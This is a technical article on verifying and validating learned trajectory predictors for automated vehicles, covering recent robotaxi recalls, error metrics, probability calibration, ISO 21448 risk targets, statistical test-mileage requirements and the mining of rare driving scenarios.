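# Verifying and validating learned trajectory predictors for automated driving, with attention to rare, safety-critical scenarios

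## What a trajectory predictor does, and how it can fail

A trajectory predictor is the part of an automated vehicle's software that forecasts where other road users will go over the next few seconds. It is a model learned from recordings of real traffic. It takes in the recent motion of nearby cars, cyclists and pedestrians, usually together with a map, and outputs several possible future paths for each of them, with a probability for each path. The automated vehicle itself is called the ego vehicle, and the planner is the software that chooses its path. The planner relies on the forecasts when it brakes, yields or carries on, so a wrong forecast can lead to a collision even when the sensors have detected everything around the vehicle. Many such errors show up in corner cases, which are unusual situations that are rare or absent in the training recordings but still matter for driving.

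### Three recalls

On 8 April 2025, an unoccupied robotaxi run by Zoox, Amazon's self-driving subsidiary, struck a passenger car in Las Vegas. Nobody was hurt. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), Zoox's safety defect notice to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describes how the failure can occur. When the robotaxi is travelling at more than 40 mph and another car pulls slowly out of a driveway at right angles to its lane and then stops, the software may make an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the car will continue into the lane. The planner may choose a path based on that prediction, and when the car stops there is no longer time to avoid it.

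Shepardson (2025), reporting for Reuters, described how the robotaxi slowed and steered right because it predicted that the car would proceed. The car stopped in the shoulder lane to yield, and the robotaxi braked hard but still hit it. Steering right would presumably have taken the robotaxi behind the car if the car had kept moving, but it closed the gap once the car stopped. At 40 mph a vehicle covers about 18 metres every second, which leaves little distance for correcting a wrong forecast.

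The public accounts disagree on how fast the car approached, which matters for reconstructing the scene. Zoox's filing describes the car as encroaching incrementally, and NHTSA's *ADS Software Error May Cause Crash* (2025), a letter acknowledging the recall, also describes a slow approach. Zoox's public statement, reprinted in James (2025), *Zoox issues software recall following Las Vegas incident*, describes the car as "quickly approaching" the robotaxi's lane. Predicting with near-certainty that the car would pull out is a more forgivable error if it was moving fast than if it was creeping.

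Zoox paused all its driverless vehicles after the crash. By 10 April the company had concluded from simulation and analysis that the fault arose only above 40 mph, and it resumed service in areas with lower maximum speeds. On 11 April it confirmed the root cause and began testing a software update in simulation and on test vehicles with drivers aboard. The recall covered 270 vehicles, and all those on public roads had the update by 17 April.

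On 11 December 2023 in Phoenix, a tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, with the truck in the shared centre turn lane and the pickup partly in the lane beside it. A Waymo vehicle came up from behind and hit the pickup. The tow truck drove on, and a few minutes later a second Waymo vehicle hit the same pickup. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), which covered 444 vehicles, Waymo attributed the fault to prediction, saying the software may have wrongly forecast the motion of a towed vehicle that stays at an angle to the truck instead of tracking behind it. Neither the filing nor the company's blog post, *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024), gives the path that the software expected. One plausible guess is that the model treated the pickup as a vehicle moving under its own power, when it could only go where the truck took it. Waymo called the configuration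 exceptionally rare, and it may well be, but vehicles running the same software can be expected to make the same mistake when they meet it, as these two did.

The third collision involved Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, and an articulated bus, which has two sections joined by a flexible coupling. On 23 March 2023 in San Francisco, the bus pulled out from its stop in front of a Cruise vehicle. The software at first perceived both sections, but then the rear one hid the front one, and the bus slowed down. Cruise explained in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023) that the software had treated the hidden front section as still moving forward and the rear section as following it, so the vehicle began braking too late. Wessling (2023), in *Cruise recalls 300 robotaxis in response to crash with bus*, put the impact at about 10 mph and quoted Cruise's chief executive,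 Kyle Vogt, who called the problem "exceptionally rare" after more than a million driverless miles. Cruise also disclosed that the faulty code had arrived in a software release on 12 January, ten weeks before the crash, so only the miles driven since then could have exposed it.

These errors are of different kinds. Zoox's wording suggests that its predictor included the possibility that the car would stop at the end of the driveway, as cars do every day, but gave it too little weight. In Phoenix, the software could not properly forecast a particular arrangement of vehicles. In San Francisco, the software gave more weight to an assumption about a hidden object than to the visible slowing of the part in front of the car. All three explanations come from the companies' own investigations.

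### Between perception and planning

Yao (2026), in *Long-term Traffic Scene Prediction via Polynomial Representations in Autonomous Driving*, describes the usual software as three stages. Perception turns camera, radar and lidar (laser ranging) readings into a list of road users with positions and speeds, placed on a map. Prediction forecasts their paths. Planning treats those paths as constraints and finds a safe and feasible path for the ego vehicle. Some recent systems use a single network trained end to end, from sensor input to planned path, though according to Yao the competitive ones usually keep prediction as an explicit intermediate task.

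What needs repair depends on which stage is at fault. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes vehicles that yielded to a school bus but could then move off before the bus had switched off its flashing lights, because the software had determined that they might be in the bus's way. A better forecast of the bus would hardly have helped, since the error was in deciding what to do next.

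The stages also influence each other, because the ego vehicle's movements change what other road users do. Yao notes that treating prediction and planning as a strict one-way sequence makes driving overly cautious. The Las Vegas crash suggests that it can also lead to prediction errors. By Zoox's account, the other driver stopped to yield to the robotaxi, so the predictor misjudged an event that was partly a response to the robotaxi itself.

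*Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (Abdel Madjid, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025) sorts a predictor's inputs into past trajectories, raw sensor data and high-definition maps, which record lanes, crossings and other fixed features. Past trajectories contain gaps and noise, and according to the survey, models trained on clean tracks will do worse in real vehicles. Public datasets fix the length and sampling rate of the trajectories. Each of the roughly 250,000 scenes in Argoverse 2 has five seconds of history and six seconds of future, sampled ten times a second. A predictor that predicts six possible paths for one car therefore outputs 360 positions and six probabilities.

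Each of these paths is a mode, one distinct future such as "pulls out" or "stops". The model needs several because the same past can lead to different futures. A car in a lane marked for both straight ahead and left may do either, and until its driver signals or begins to turn, its motion doesn't show which. A model limited to one path tends to predict a compromise between the possible futures. For a car at a driveway that may stop or pull out, the compromise is a car stranded across the lane, which is perhaps the least likely outcome. With several modes and their probabilities, the planner can prepare for the likely future and keep enough room for the others.

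Engineers train such a model by giving it the first seconds of recorded scenes and comparing its predicted paths with what the road users did next. A common method corrects only the path closest to the recorded one and raises that path's probability. Engineers repeat this over the whole dataset until the errors stop shrinking.

### Measuring the error in metres

The standard scores are distances. Let d₁, d₂ and so on up to dₙ be the straight-line distances in metres between the predicted and the actual position at each of n future time steps. Average displacement error (ADE) and final displacement error (FDE) are then:

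ADE = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) / n

FDE = dₙ

For a predictor with several modes, researchers usually report the lowest error among K predicted paths, written minADE and minFDE, with K commonly set to 1 or 6. If the model outputs more than K paths, only the K most probable are scored. Miss rate is the share of road users for whom none of the K paths is close enough to the actual path, often defined as within 2 metres at the end point.

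In an invented example, a car edges one metre out of a driveway and stops. The predictor outputs two possible paths and ranks "pulls out" first.

| Time | True position | "Pulls out" | Error | "Stops" | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 1.0 m | 2.0 m | 1.0 m | 1.0 m | 0.0 m |
| 2 s | 1.0 m | 5.0 m | 4.0 m | 1.5 m | 0.5 m |
| 3 s | 1.0 m | 9.0 m | 8.0 m | 1.5 m | 0.5 m |

"Pulls out" has an ADE of 13/3, or about 4.3 metres, and an FDE of 8 metres. "Stops" has an ADE of about 0.3 metres and an FDE of 0.5 metres. With K = 1 the predictor scores 4.3 and 8 metres and records a miss. With K = 2 it scores 0.3 and 0.5 metres and records no miss, because best-of-K scoring uses the most accurate of the K paths, whatever its rank. The K = 2 scores look excellent, but a planner that followed the top-ranked path would still have driven as if the car were pulling out.

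One variant does take the probability into account. *LANet* (2025), a paper on a predictor that uses lane boundaries, defines brier-minFDE as minFDE plus (1 − p)², where p is the probability that the model gave its most accurate path. This adds at most 1, so even if "stops" had a probability of zero, the score would rise only from 0.5 to 1.5, although the favoured path was wrong by 8 metres.

Metrics with the same name do not always measure the same quantity. For minADE, Yao picks the best path by its average error, whereas *LANet* and the survey *Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) pick it by its end-point error. Argoverse 2 uses a fixed miss threshold of 2 metres, while the Waymo Open Motion Dataset sets separate limits along and across the direction of travel, and these grow with speed and time. Abdel Madjid and colleagues instead use "miss rate" for the share of road users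 that the software never detected. A specification that names a metric should therefore give its formula.

*Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (2021), which introduced the Waymo dataset, reports that forecasts assuming constant velocity had an average error of 11.0 metres over eight seconds for vehicles. The best neural baseline reduced this to 1.34 metres. The comparison favours the network, which made six predictions per vehicle while the constant-velocity method made one. Even with six predictions, the network missed a quarter of the vehicles.

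Averages over thousands of cases also hide the ones that matter most for safety. If a predictor is off by half a metre in 999 cases and by 8 metres in one, its mean error is 0.51 metres. *Safety-oriented pedestrian trajectory prediction at urban intersections using time-to-collision and crossing-zone context* (2026) therefore supplements ADE and FDE with the share of cases whose error exceeds a set threshold, and with the mean and median error in that group. These measures expose large errors but do not show which ones are dangerous. *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* (2026) compares displacement errors with human judgements of whether a planned path added a threat. Larger errors were associated with more hazards within one planner's output, but the association was weaker across planners. The paths were plans for the ego vehicle, so the result applies to predictors only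 by analogy. The analogy is fair, since a predictor can be eight metres off about a car driving away behind the ego vehicle without creating any danger.

### Verification, validation and two kinds of calibration

Verification means checking that the model meets its written specification. Validation means checking that the model supports safe driving when used in the vehicle within its operational design domain (ODD), the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the vehicle is meant to drive itself. A predictor can pass verification but fail validation. For example, if the specification requires a minFDE below 1 metre over the predictor's two most probable paths, the driveway predictor in the table passes with 0.5 metres. The vehicle may still crash, because the specification has no requirement about probabilities. ISO 21448, the standard on the safety of the intended functionality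 (SOTIF), covers such hazards, in which the software works as built but the specification or performance falls short. A predictor can also fail verification without affecting the driving, for example by breaking a requirement on distant, irrelevant cars.

"Calibration" has two meanings in work on trajectory predictors. In traffic engineering, parameter calibration means adjusting a simulation's parameters, such as the gap that simulated drivers keep to the car ahead, until the simulated traffic matches measurements from a real road. The equivalent for a neural network is training or fine-tuning. In statistics, probability calibration means that a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often events occur, so events given a probability of 80 per cent happen about 80 per cent of the time.

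A predictor needs both well-fitted parameters and calibrated probabilities. Without well-fitted parameters, its paths are wrong, and even calibrated probabilities are of little use to a planner when the paths are wrong. Without calibrated probabilities, it can predict both futures of the driveway car correctly and still leave the planner certain of the wrong one. Neither property guarantees the other. If a predictor gave every car in a driveway the same chance of pulling out, equal to the overall share that do, its probabilities would be perfectly calibrated but would give the planner no information specific to the car in front of it. Similarly, a low minADE is no evidence that the probabilities are calibrated, a point the 2021 Waymo dataset paper makes in arguing for a metric that uses the model's confidence scores.

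Someone who confuses the two senses of "calibrated" may take "calibrated on 250,000 scenes" to mean that events given a 90 per cent probability happen about 90 per cent of the time. The confusion can also lead engineers to make a predictor's probabilities less accurate while trying to fix it. Fine-tuning on a dataset with many stopping cars calibrates the predictor's parameters, but it may push the stated probability of stopping well above the frequency on real roads.

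One crash cannot establish that a predictor's probabilities are poorly calibrated, although Zoox's phrase "inaccurately confident" seems to describe that problem. If a predictor correctly assigns a 90 per cent probability to a car pulling out, the car will still stop about one time in ten. Telling bad luck from overconfidence takes many similar encounters. Either way, the planner needs a safe option for when the less likely outcome occurs.

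### The order of the work

The steps run roughly as follows, and a failure at any of them sends the engineers back to an earlier one.

1. Set the target and decide how much evidence it requires.
2. Collect rare and safety-critical scenarios, the latter being those in which a collision is close unless someone acts.
3. Tune the model on them without making it worse elsewhere.
4. Check the stated probabilities against observed frequencies.
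5. Put statistical error bounds around the predictions.
6. Verify the predictor against its specification.
7. Validate it by the driving it produces.
8. Watch it after release.
9. Judge whether the evidence is enough for certification.

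## Setting the target and the amount of evidence needed

No predictor is right every time, so engineers must decide how often it may be badly wrong. They start from the acceptable crash risk for the whole vehicle and work out how much of that risk forecasting errors may cause. This limit also determines how much testing they need to show that the predictor meets it. For rare events, gathering that evidence is usually harder than choosing the limit.

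### The terms of ISO 21448

ISO 21448, the SOTIF standard, came out in 2022. It complements the older ISO 26262, which deals with hazards from malfunctions, such as a failed processor. Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023) point out in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* that the UN regulation on automated lane-keeping systems requires assessors to be competent in ISO 21448, so manufacturers seeking approval can hardly ignore it.

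The standard defines a functional insufficiency as either a gap in the specification or a limit on what the system can do. A triggering condition is something in a scenario that exposes the insufficiency, and the two together produce hazardous behaviour by the vehicle. In the Las Vegas crash, the insufficiency was the predictor's overconfidence about cars leaving driveways, the triggering condition was a car that came out and then stopped, and the hazardous behaviour was taking a path that was safe only if the car kept moving. Whether such behaviour ends in a crash depends on the surroundings. In this case, the vehicle was travelling above 40 mph and had too little road left to brake in time.

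Engineers can test known hazardous scenarios directly. The standard also requires them to look for unknown ones, for instance by driving a test fleet for long periods, and to show that the remaining risk from these is acceptable. A pickup towed at an angle was presumably an unknown scenario for Waymo until December 2023.

An acceptance criterion states the level of risk that counts as reasonable, for example one crash per 100 million miles. A validation target is a value that engineers use to argue that they have met the criterion, such as a distance to drive without failure. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk for assisted and automated driving* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual ways of justifying a criterion, including a positive risk balance, under which the system must prevent more harm than it causes, and GAMAB (a French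 acronym), under which it must be at least as good as comparable systems already in use. The standard's example for automatic emergency braking divides the distance that all vehicles drive in a year by the number of rear-end collisions, then requires the system to brake without cause no more often than human drivers have such collisions.

All this leaves manufacturers a good deal of freedom. Putze and colleagues found that the relevant clauses never require anyone to quantify risk. "Harm" also means only injury to people, so the Las Vegas crash, in which nobody was hurt, would not count. The example below is stricter because it limits crashes of any kind.

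### From a crash limit to a limit on predictions

Take the car that edges out of a driveway, with the predictor sure that it will pull out, and the car then stops. All the numbers in this example are invented for illustration. The crash rate from this scenario is a product of three factors:

crashes per mile = encounters per mile × share of encounters with a badly wrong prediction × share of badly wrong predictions that end in a crash

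Suppose the manufacturer allows one crash per 100 million miles from this scenario. The vehicle meets a car edging out of a driveway once every 1,000 miles, and one badly wrong prediction in 100 ends in a crash, because in the other 99 cases the planner brakes in time or the other driver reacts. Then:

allowed share of badly wrong predictions = (1/100,000,000) ÷ (1/1,000 × 1/100) = 1/1,000

The predictor can be badly wrong in at most one of every 1,000 driveway encounters. This limit is looser than the crash limit because the rarity of the encounters and the ability to recover from a bad prediction provide most of the required safety.

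Test engineers need a definition of "badly wrong" that they can apply. They can compare a detector's output with what was really there, but Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, note that a predictor has no such ground truth at the moment it predicts. They consider a prediction good if it reflects the distribution of possible futures, and they count ruling out a turn that another vehicle could plausibly make as an error. They also argue that a momentary error is seldom dangerous and that engineers should define the hazardous pattern of errors over time. For the driveway, a workable definition might be that the predictor gives "stops" too little probability for the planner to leave room for it, and continues to do so until braking can no longer prevent a collision.

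Under this definition, a limit on the predictor means little without the planner's rule for ignoring unlikely futures. If the planner ignores any future with a probability below 1 per cent, up to one in 100 of the cars whose possible stop it ignores may stop after all, even if the predictor's probabilities are perfectly accurate. That is ten times the allowed share. To meet the limit, the planner would have to ignore only much less likely futures, or keep a way out in every case.

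### Faults in the standard's own formula

An annex of ISO 21448 contains a similar calculation. It sets the acceptable rate of harm equal to the rate of hazardous behaviour multiplied by three conditional probabilities:

A = R × P(E | HB) × P(C | E) × P(S | C)

The tolerable rate R of hazardous behaviour (HB) is the acceptable rate of harm A divided by three probabilities: that the behaviour occurs in a situation where it can do harm (E), that nobody manages to control it (C), and that the resulting harm has the given severity (S). Putze and colleagues found three faults in this calculation.

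The formula leaves out the situation and the vehicle's behaviour, but the chance of severe harm should depend on both as well as on the loss of control. Collisions at 45 mph and 15 mph are both uncontrolled, but those at 45 mph injure people more often.

The formula also doesn't sum over the different behaviours that can lead to the same harm, each of which uses up part of the same allowance. In the driveway example, a predictor can also predict with high confidence that the car will stop when it actually pulls out. If both errors were equally common and equally dangerous, each could occur in only one encounter out of 2,000. Leaving out the second error would also favour a predictor that always predicted "stops".

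Finally, the annex treats the conditional probabilities as known from field data, but they often depend on the system itself. Even the number of encounters depends on it, since a robotaxi that mostly uses main roads passes fewer driveways. Zoox changed its exposure when it resumed service only in areas with lower maximum speeds.

The corrected version from Putze and colleagues is an upper bound, summed over every known combination of triggering condition T, hazardous behaviour B and hazardous event E that can lead to harm H:

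P(H) ≤ Σ P(T) × P(B | T) × P(E | B, T) × P(H | E, B, T)

The driveway calculation is one term of this sum. The bound counts overlapping cases more than once, so it may overstate the risk, which is the safer error. Putze and colleagues leave the method for finding the numbers to later work.

### The rule of three

How many driveway encounters must the predictor get through to show that it is within its limit of one in 1,000? Let p be its true rate of badly wrong predictions. If the encounters are independent, the chance of n in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Engineers want this chance to be at most 5 per cent for any predictor that breaks the limit, so that a bad one seldom passes by luck. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and solving for n gives:

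n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

The approximation 3/p works because ln(0.05) is approximately −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p. For p = 1/1,000, this gives about 3,000 encounters, which would take about 3 million miles of driving if the vehicle meets them only by chance, once every 1,000 miles.

Zero failures in n trials gives an upper 95 per cent confidence limit of 3/n on the failure rate. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this "rule of three" to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, provided that they have more than 30 patients.

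The confidence level is a choice, and ISO 21448 prescribes none. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, note that the car industry sometimes uses 50 per cent for components. For the driveway example, still with invented numbers, the choice makes this difference:

| Confidence | Encounters without failure | Miles, if met by chance |
|---|---|---|
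| 50% | 693 | 0.7 million |
| 95% | 2,995 | 3.0 million |
| 99% | 4,603 | 4.6 million |

A test that allows no failures needs the fewest encounters, but it often fails good predictors. A predictor that is badly wrong once in 2,000 encounters, half the limit of 1 in 1,000, has only a 22 per cent chance of getting through 3,000 without a failure. To have an 80 per cent chance, it would have to be about 13 times better than the limit. Planners can allow some failures if they fix the number beforehand, but the test then needs more encounters. For the same limit and a true rate of 1 in 2,000, Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues (2020) calculated in *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* that a test with 95 per cent confidence and an 80 per cent chance of passing needs 19,439 samples and allows 12 failures. In the driveway example that would be more than 19 million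 miles, against 3 million for the failure-free test.

In a fixed test, engineers may not keep driving after a failure until the results look good again. Betschinske and colleagues explain that every extension gives a bad system another chance to pass by luck. The engineers must modify the system, if the failure was serious enough, and restart the test from zero. Sequential tests, which check the evidence as it arrives, allow early stopping, but only if the engineers set the stopping boundaries conservatively.

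### Evidence from the component and from the road

Testing the crash limit directly would take 300 million miles (3 × 100 million) without a crash of this kind. Testing the limit on badly wrong predictions takes 3 million. This hundredfold reduction depends entirely on the assumption that one badly wrong prediction in 100 ends in a crash, which also needs evidence. By the rule of three, showing this on the road would take about 300 badly wrong predictions without a crash. A predictor at its limit makes one every million miles, so collecting 300 would again take 300 million miles. Splitting the target this way reduces the driving needed only if engineers can establish how often these predictions end in crashes by other means, usually simulation or staged tests on a closed track.

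Vaicenavicius and colleagues show how to combine evidence from separate sources, with the example of a vehicle that drives along a straight road at constant speed and brakes for stationary objects. The expected number of collisions is the expected number of objects times the probability of failing to brake for one. In their example, the target is fewer than one collision per 100,000 km. The vehicle meets this target if road statistics show fewer than one object per 100 km and tests show that the perception system overlooks fewer than one in 1,000 objects.

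The error probabilities of the limits also add up. If one limit may be wrong with probability α₁ and the other with α₂, both hold with a confidence of at least 1 − (α₁ + α₂). In the driveway example, three limits at 95 per cent confidence each would guarantee only 85 per cent confidence in their product. For 95 per cent overall, each limit could be allowed a third of the 5 per cent error probability, which raises the number of failure-free encounters needed from about 3,000 to about 4,100.

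For a stricter target of one collision per million km at 90 per cent confidence, Vaicenavicius and colleagues needed 15,922 perception samples and about 26,500 km of road data, assuming the true rates were half their limits. Showing the same by driving alone would take at least 2.3 million km without a collision. The road data can also be reused when the perception system changes.

A trajectory predictor is a harder case, and Vaicenavicius and colleagues warn that tracking and prediction introduce complex dependencies. The driver at the end of a driveway reacts to the car, whereas an object lying in the road does not. Vaicenavicius and colleagues' handling of repeated measurements is easier to apply to prediction. The perception system observes each object several times, but errors in successive images are probably related, so they assume the worst case, in which all the observations fail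 together. A predictor that updates its forecast ten times a second likewise produces many forecasts of the same car, so engineers should count the encounter once.

Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways of reducing the distance a vehicle must drive, including this kind of decomposition. They found that none is both fully worked out and generally accepted, and that none can completely replace road testing. Some help with parts of the problem. Extreme value analysis, for example, estimates how often failures occur from how often near misses do, but the estimate depends heavily on how engineers measure closeness to failure.

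### Fatalities and the curse of rarity

The best-known figure in this field comes from Kalra and Paddock, who applied the failure-free formula to the 2013 rate for US drivers of 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles. They found that autonomous vehicles would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that their fatality rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 vehicles driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance, compared with 50 days for the 3 million miles in the driveway example.

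That figure is a lower bound. If the automated vehicles' fatality rate is about the same as human drivers', estimating it to within 20 per cent takes around 8.8 billion miles, over which about 96 deaths would occur. Less serious events are more frequent, so their rates can be assessed sooner. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, and a few million miles without such an event would be enough to show that a fleet does no worse. A real fleet is unlikely to achieve this, however. Google's test vehicles were involved in 11 crashes in about 1.3 million miles up to 2015. A larger fleet would cover the same required distance in less time.

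Kalra and Paddock also observed that the better the vehicles get, the harder their safety is to measure. Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, extend the point to learning. Safety-critical events are rare and depend on a huge number of variables, such as weather, road layout and the behaviour of everyone nearby, so most recorded data carry very little information about them. An improving system also produces fewer of these events to learn from. According to Liu and Feng, ordinary data in perception often outnumber safety-critical data by more than a million to one, while existing methods for unbalanced data cope with ratios of up to about a thousand to one.

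They back this with a theorem about training. A neural network learns from an estimate of how each parameter should change, averaged over a batch of examples. If only the rare examples contribute to that average, the ordinary ones add noise, and the variance of the estimate is at least 10ʳ times what it would be with the ordinary examples' contributions removed, where r is the rarity (6 for an event with a probability of one in a million). The condition fits their own case, training a model to stage dangerous manoeuvres for tests. It fits a trajectory predictor less well, because a predictor does learn useful things from ordinary driving, such as how cars slow down before they stop. The factor of a million should therefore not be applied to predictors. Examples are still scarce, though, because the driveway predictor at its limit would produce only one badly wrong case every million miles.

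Liu and Feng suggest making better use of rare-event data, building models that generalise better, and reducing the number of dangerous situations. A manufacturer can also seek out the encounters by running a test fleet on streets lined with driveways, which might collect 3,000 of them in far fewer than 3 million miles. The manufacturer must still correct the result for the difference between those streets and ordinary routes, and Betschinske and colleagues found no published work that quantifies the distance saved this way.

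### What breaks the arithmetic

The rule of three assumes that encounters are independent. Suppose the 3,000 encounters come from 100 driveways, 30 at each, and that success depends entirely on the driveway, perhaps because a hedge hides the car at some of them. The test then amounts to 100 independent trials, and the upper limit on the failure rate is 3 per cent, 30 times the allowed share. Real dependence will be weaker, but a test report should state how many different places, drivers and days the test covers.

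Test results apply to the software version that produced them. Betschinske and colleagues note that even small changes to a system can shift its behaviour considerably, which makes older results a poor guide. Cruise's faulty code had been on the road for only ten weeks when it caused a crash. If the sensors stay the same, replaying recorded encounters through a new version of the predictor avoids much of the repeat driving. Replay works less well once engineers have used failures in those recordings to repair the model, because the recordings are then no longer an independent test. It also cannot show how the other driver would have reacted to a vehicle that behaved differently.

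The bound from Putze and colleagues assumes that harm comes only from combinations that engineers have identified. By the rule of three, if a fleet drives 3 million miles without meeting a certain type of scenario, engineers can say with 95 per cent confidence that it occurs less than once per million miles. If the vehicle always crashed in it, that one type could still cause up to 100 times as many crashes as are allowed in the driveway scenario. There may also be many such types, each too rare to have turned up.

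The figure of one crash per 100 badly wrong predictions depends on the predictor and the planner it works with. The crash rate can change sharply with how long an error lasts. In a simulation by Czarnecki and Kuwajima, a vehicle braked for a stationary car whose detection was suppressed for a number of consecutive frames. With 23 missing frames there was no collision in 100 runs. With 24 there was a collision in 17 per cent of the runs, and with 27 in all of them. A prediction that stays wrong for slightly too long should have much the same effect as these detection errors.

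A retrained predictor may therefore make fewer errors and still be more dangerous. Suppose retraining mostly removes the brief mistakes, which the planner would have recovered from anyway, and one in ten of the remaining errors ends in a crash. In the driveway example, a predictor that exactly meets its limit of one badly wrong prediction per 1,000 encounters would then cause one crash per 10 million miles, ten times what the manufacturer allowed. Engineers have to remeasure the recovery rate for each new version and recalculate the limit from it.

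## Collecting rare and safety-critical scenarios

To show that the driveway predictor is badly wrong in at most one of every 1,000 encounters, a team needs thousands of encounters to test it on and more to train it on. Waiting for them on the road is slow because they are rare, a problem known as the curse of rarity. Teams therefore search existing recordings, study crashes, put people in driving simulators and generate scenarios by computer. Each source distorts real traffic in some way, which affects how the team can use its data.

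### A taxonomy of trajectory corner cases

Rösch, Heidecker and colleagues (2022), in *Space, Time, and Interaction*, define a trajectory corner case as a highly relevant trajectory that is usually also very rare and anomalous. Relevance depends on the task. In their example, a pedestrian stops in the middle of the road to tie her shoes. Her path is relevant for training a pedestrian predictor but hardly relevant for safe driving if the nearest car is far away.

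They classify corner cases by cause and by the data needed to detect them. Sometimes the trajectory of the road user who caused the case is enough, as when a car takes a sharp bend too fast. Other cases also require the trajectories of other road users, information about the surroundings, or both. A car that runs a red light may move exactly like one that crosses on green, so detecting it requires knowing the state of the signal.

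| Cause | Example | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | A driver overlooks crossing traffic and nearly hits it | Trajectories of all involved |
| Decision making | A driver takes a sharp bend too fast | Own trajectory |
| Goal and risk tolerance | A driver cuts a corner | Own trajectory, surroundings |
| Execution | A driver who means to yield brakes too little and rolls into the junction | All trajectories, surroundings |
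| Body (of the person or vehicle) | A tyre bursts | Own trajectory |
| Attention or computing capacity | Any of the above, when capacity runs short | Varies |
| Knowledge | A driver takes a pedestrian who is looking away to be yielding | Trajectories of all involved |
| Environment | A car aquaplanes off the road | Own trajectory, surroundings |
| Trajectory recording | The software fails to track a car in the camera image | Not subdivided |
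| Map and sign data | A priority sign is missing from the dataset | Not subdivided |

Seven causes can each occur with any of the four combinations of data, which makes 28 categories. Attention, recording errors and map errors add one category each, for a total of 31. A team that mistakes recording or map errors for unusual driving will train its predictor on events that never happened.

The cause is often ambiguous. If a driver blinded by low winter sun takes someone's right of way, the cause could be the environment, perception or a willingness to take risks, so Rösch and colleagues suggest assigning several categories. The driveway car may likewise have rolled out too far because its driver braked late or saw the ego vehicle late, and the recording will rarely show which. The taxonomy is probably most useful as a checklist for finding gaps in a collection, such as one with hundreds of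 impatient lane changes but no burst tyres.

Much of the literature calls these situations edge cases. Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues (2024) note in their survey, *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving*, that some researchers use that term only for a single extreme condition, such as very poor visibility, and use "corner case" for an unusual combination of ordinary conditions.

### Rare, critical and difficult

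Rare scenarios are not always dangerous, and dangerous ones can be easy to predict. Rao, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *SAIL*, therefore separately measure a baseline predictor's error, the collision risk, and the complexity of the road user's own motion. They also point out that a scenario hard for one model may be trivial for another, so a list of "difficult" scenarios is meaningful only if it names the model.

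A wide load moving slowly at a steady speed is rare but easy to predict. Hard braking in dense traffic is common but can be critical for the car behind. The pickup that two Waymo vehicles hit in Phoenix was rare, critical and difficult for their software. The driveway car is difficult for this particular predictor, but critical only when the ego vehicle is too close and too fast to stop. Because the driveway case is fairly common, a search for rare motion alone would probably miss it.

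### Mining driving logs

The usual way to search a fleet's recordings is to compute a criticality measure for every moment and keep the worst ones. The best-known measure is time to collision (TTC), the time until two road users would collide if they carried on as they are. In its original form, as *A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics Comparing Vehicle Performance* (2023) describes it, TTC applies to a vehicle following another on a straight road, both at steady speed:

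TTC = gap between the vehicles / closing speed

If an ego vehicle travelling at 20 m/s (about 45 mph) is 24 metres behind a car travelling at 12 m/s, the closing speed is 8 m/s and the TTC is 3 seconds. Whether that is critical depends on the threshold used. Rahmani and colleagues cite a study of near misses between vehicles and pedestrians in which a threshold of 2 seconds worked best.

TTC suits car-following but is much less reliable at junctions, according to *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021), a review of such measures. The driveway example shows why, again with invented numbers. The ego vehicle is 40 metres from the driveway at 20 m/s, and a car creeping out at 1 m/s is 2.5 metres from the ego vehicle's path. The ego vehicle arrives after 2 seconds and is clear by about 2.3 seconds, while the car would arrive at 2.5 seconds. No collision is predicted, so the TTC is infinite.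 If the car creeps at 1.2 m/s instead, it hits the ego vehicle's side after 2.1 seconds, so the TTC is 2.1 seconds. A speed difference of 0.2 m/s, smaller than many tracking errors, decides whether the filter keeps the encounter. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) makes the same general criticism, that time-based measures of this kind count only vehicles on a collision course.

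Other measures cover some of these gaps:

- **Post-encroachment time** is the time between one road user leaving a shared area and another entering it. It would be about 0.2 seconds for the car creeping at 1 m/s, which is clearly critical, but it has no value if the car stops before entering.
- **Distance of closest encounter** is the smallest distance between the two, so it has a value even when nobody enters the other's path.
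- **Worst time to collision** considers every path that the two road users could physically take, not just the one they are on. It would catch the creeping car along with many harmless ones.
- **Brake threat number** is the deceleration needed to avoid a collision divided by the most the vehicle can achieve. Stopping from 20 m/s within 40 metres takes 5 m/s², so with a maximum of 8 m/s² the number is about 0.6. Rahmani and colleagues cite a comparison that found it steadier over time than TTC.

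A filter's sensitivity is the share of critical situations that it catches, and its specificity is the share of uncritical ones that it correctly discards. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* argues that a first pass through the data needs high sensitivity and can tolerate lower specificity. When critical clips are rare, though, even a filter with good specificity leaves many uncritical clips to sort out. If 1,000 clips in a million are critical, a filter with 95 per cent sensitivity and specificity returns 950 critical clips and 49,950 uncritical ones, so about one in 54 is critical. Test vehicles can also run the filter while driving and store only the clips it selects, which saves storage but prevents the team from searching the discarded data later with a better measure.

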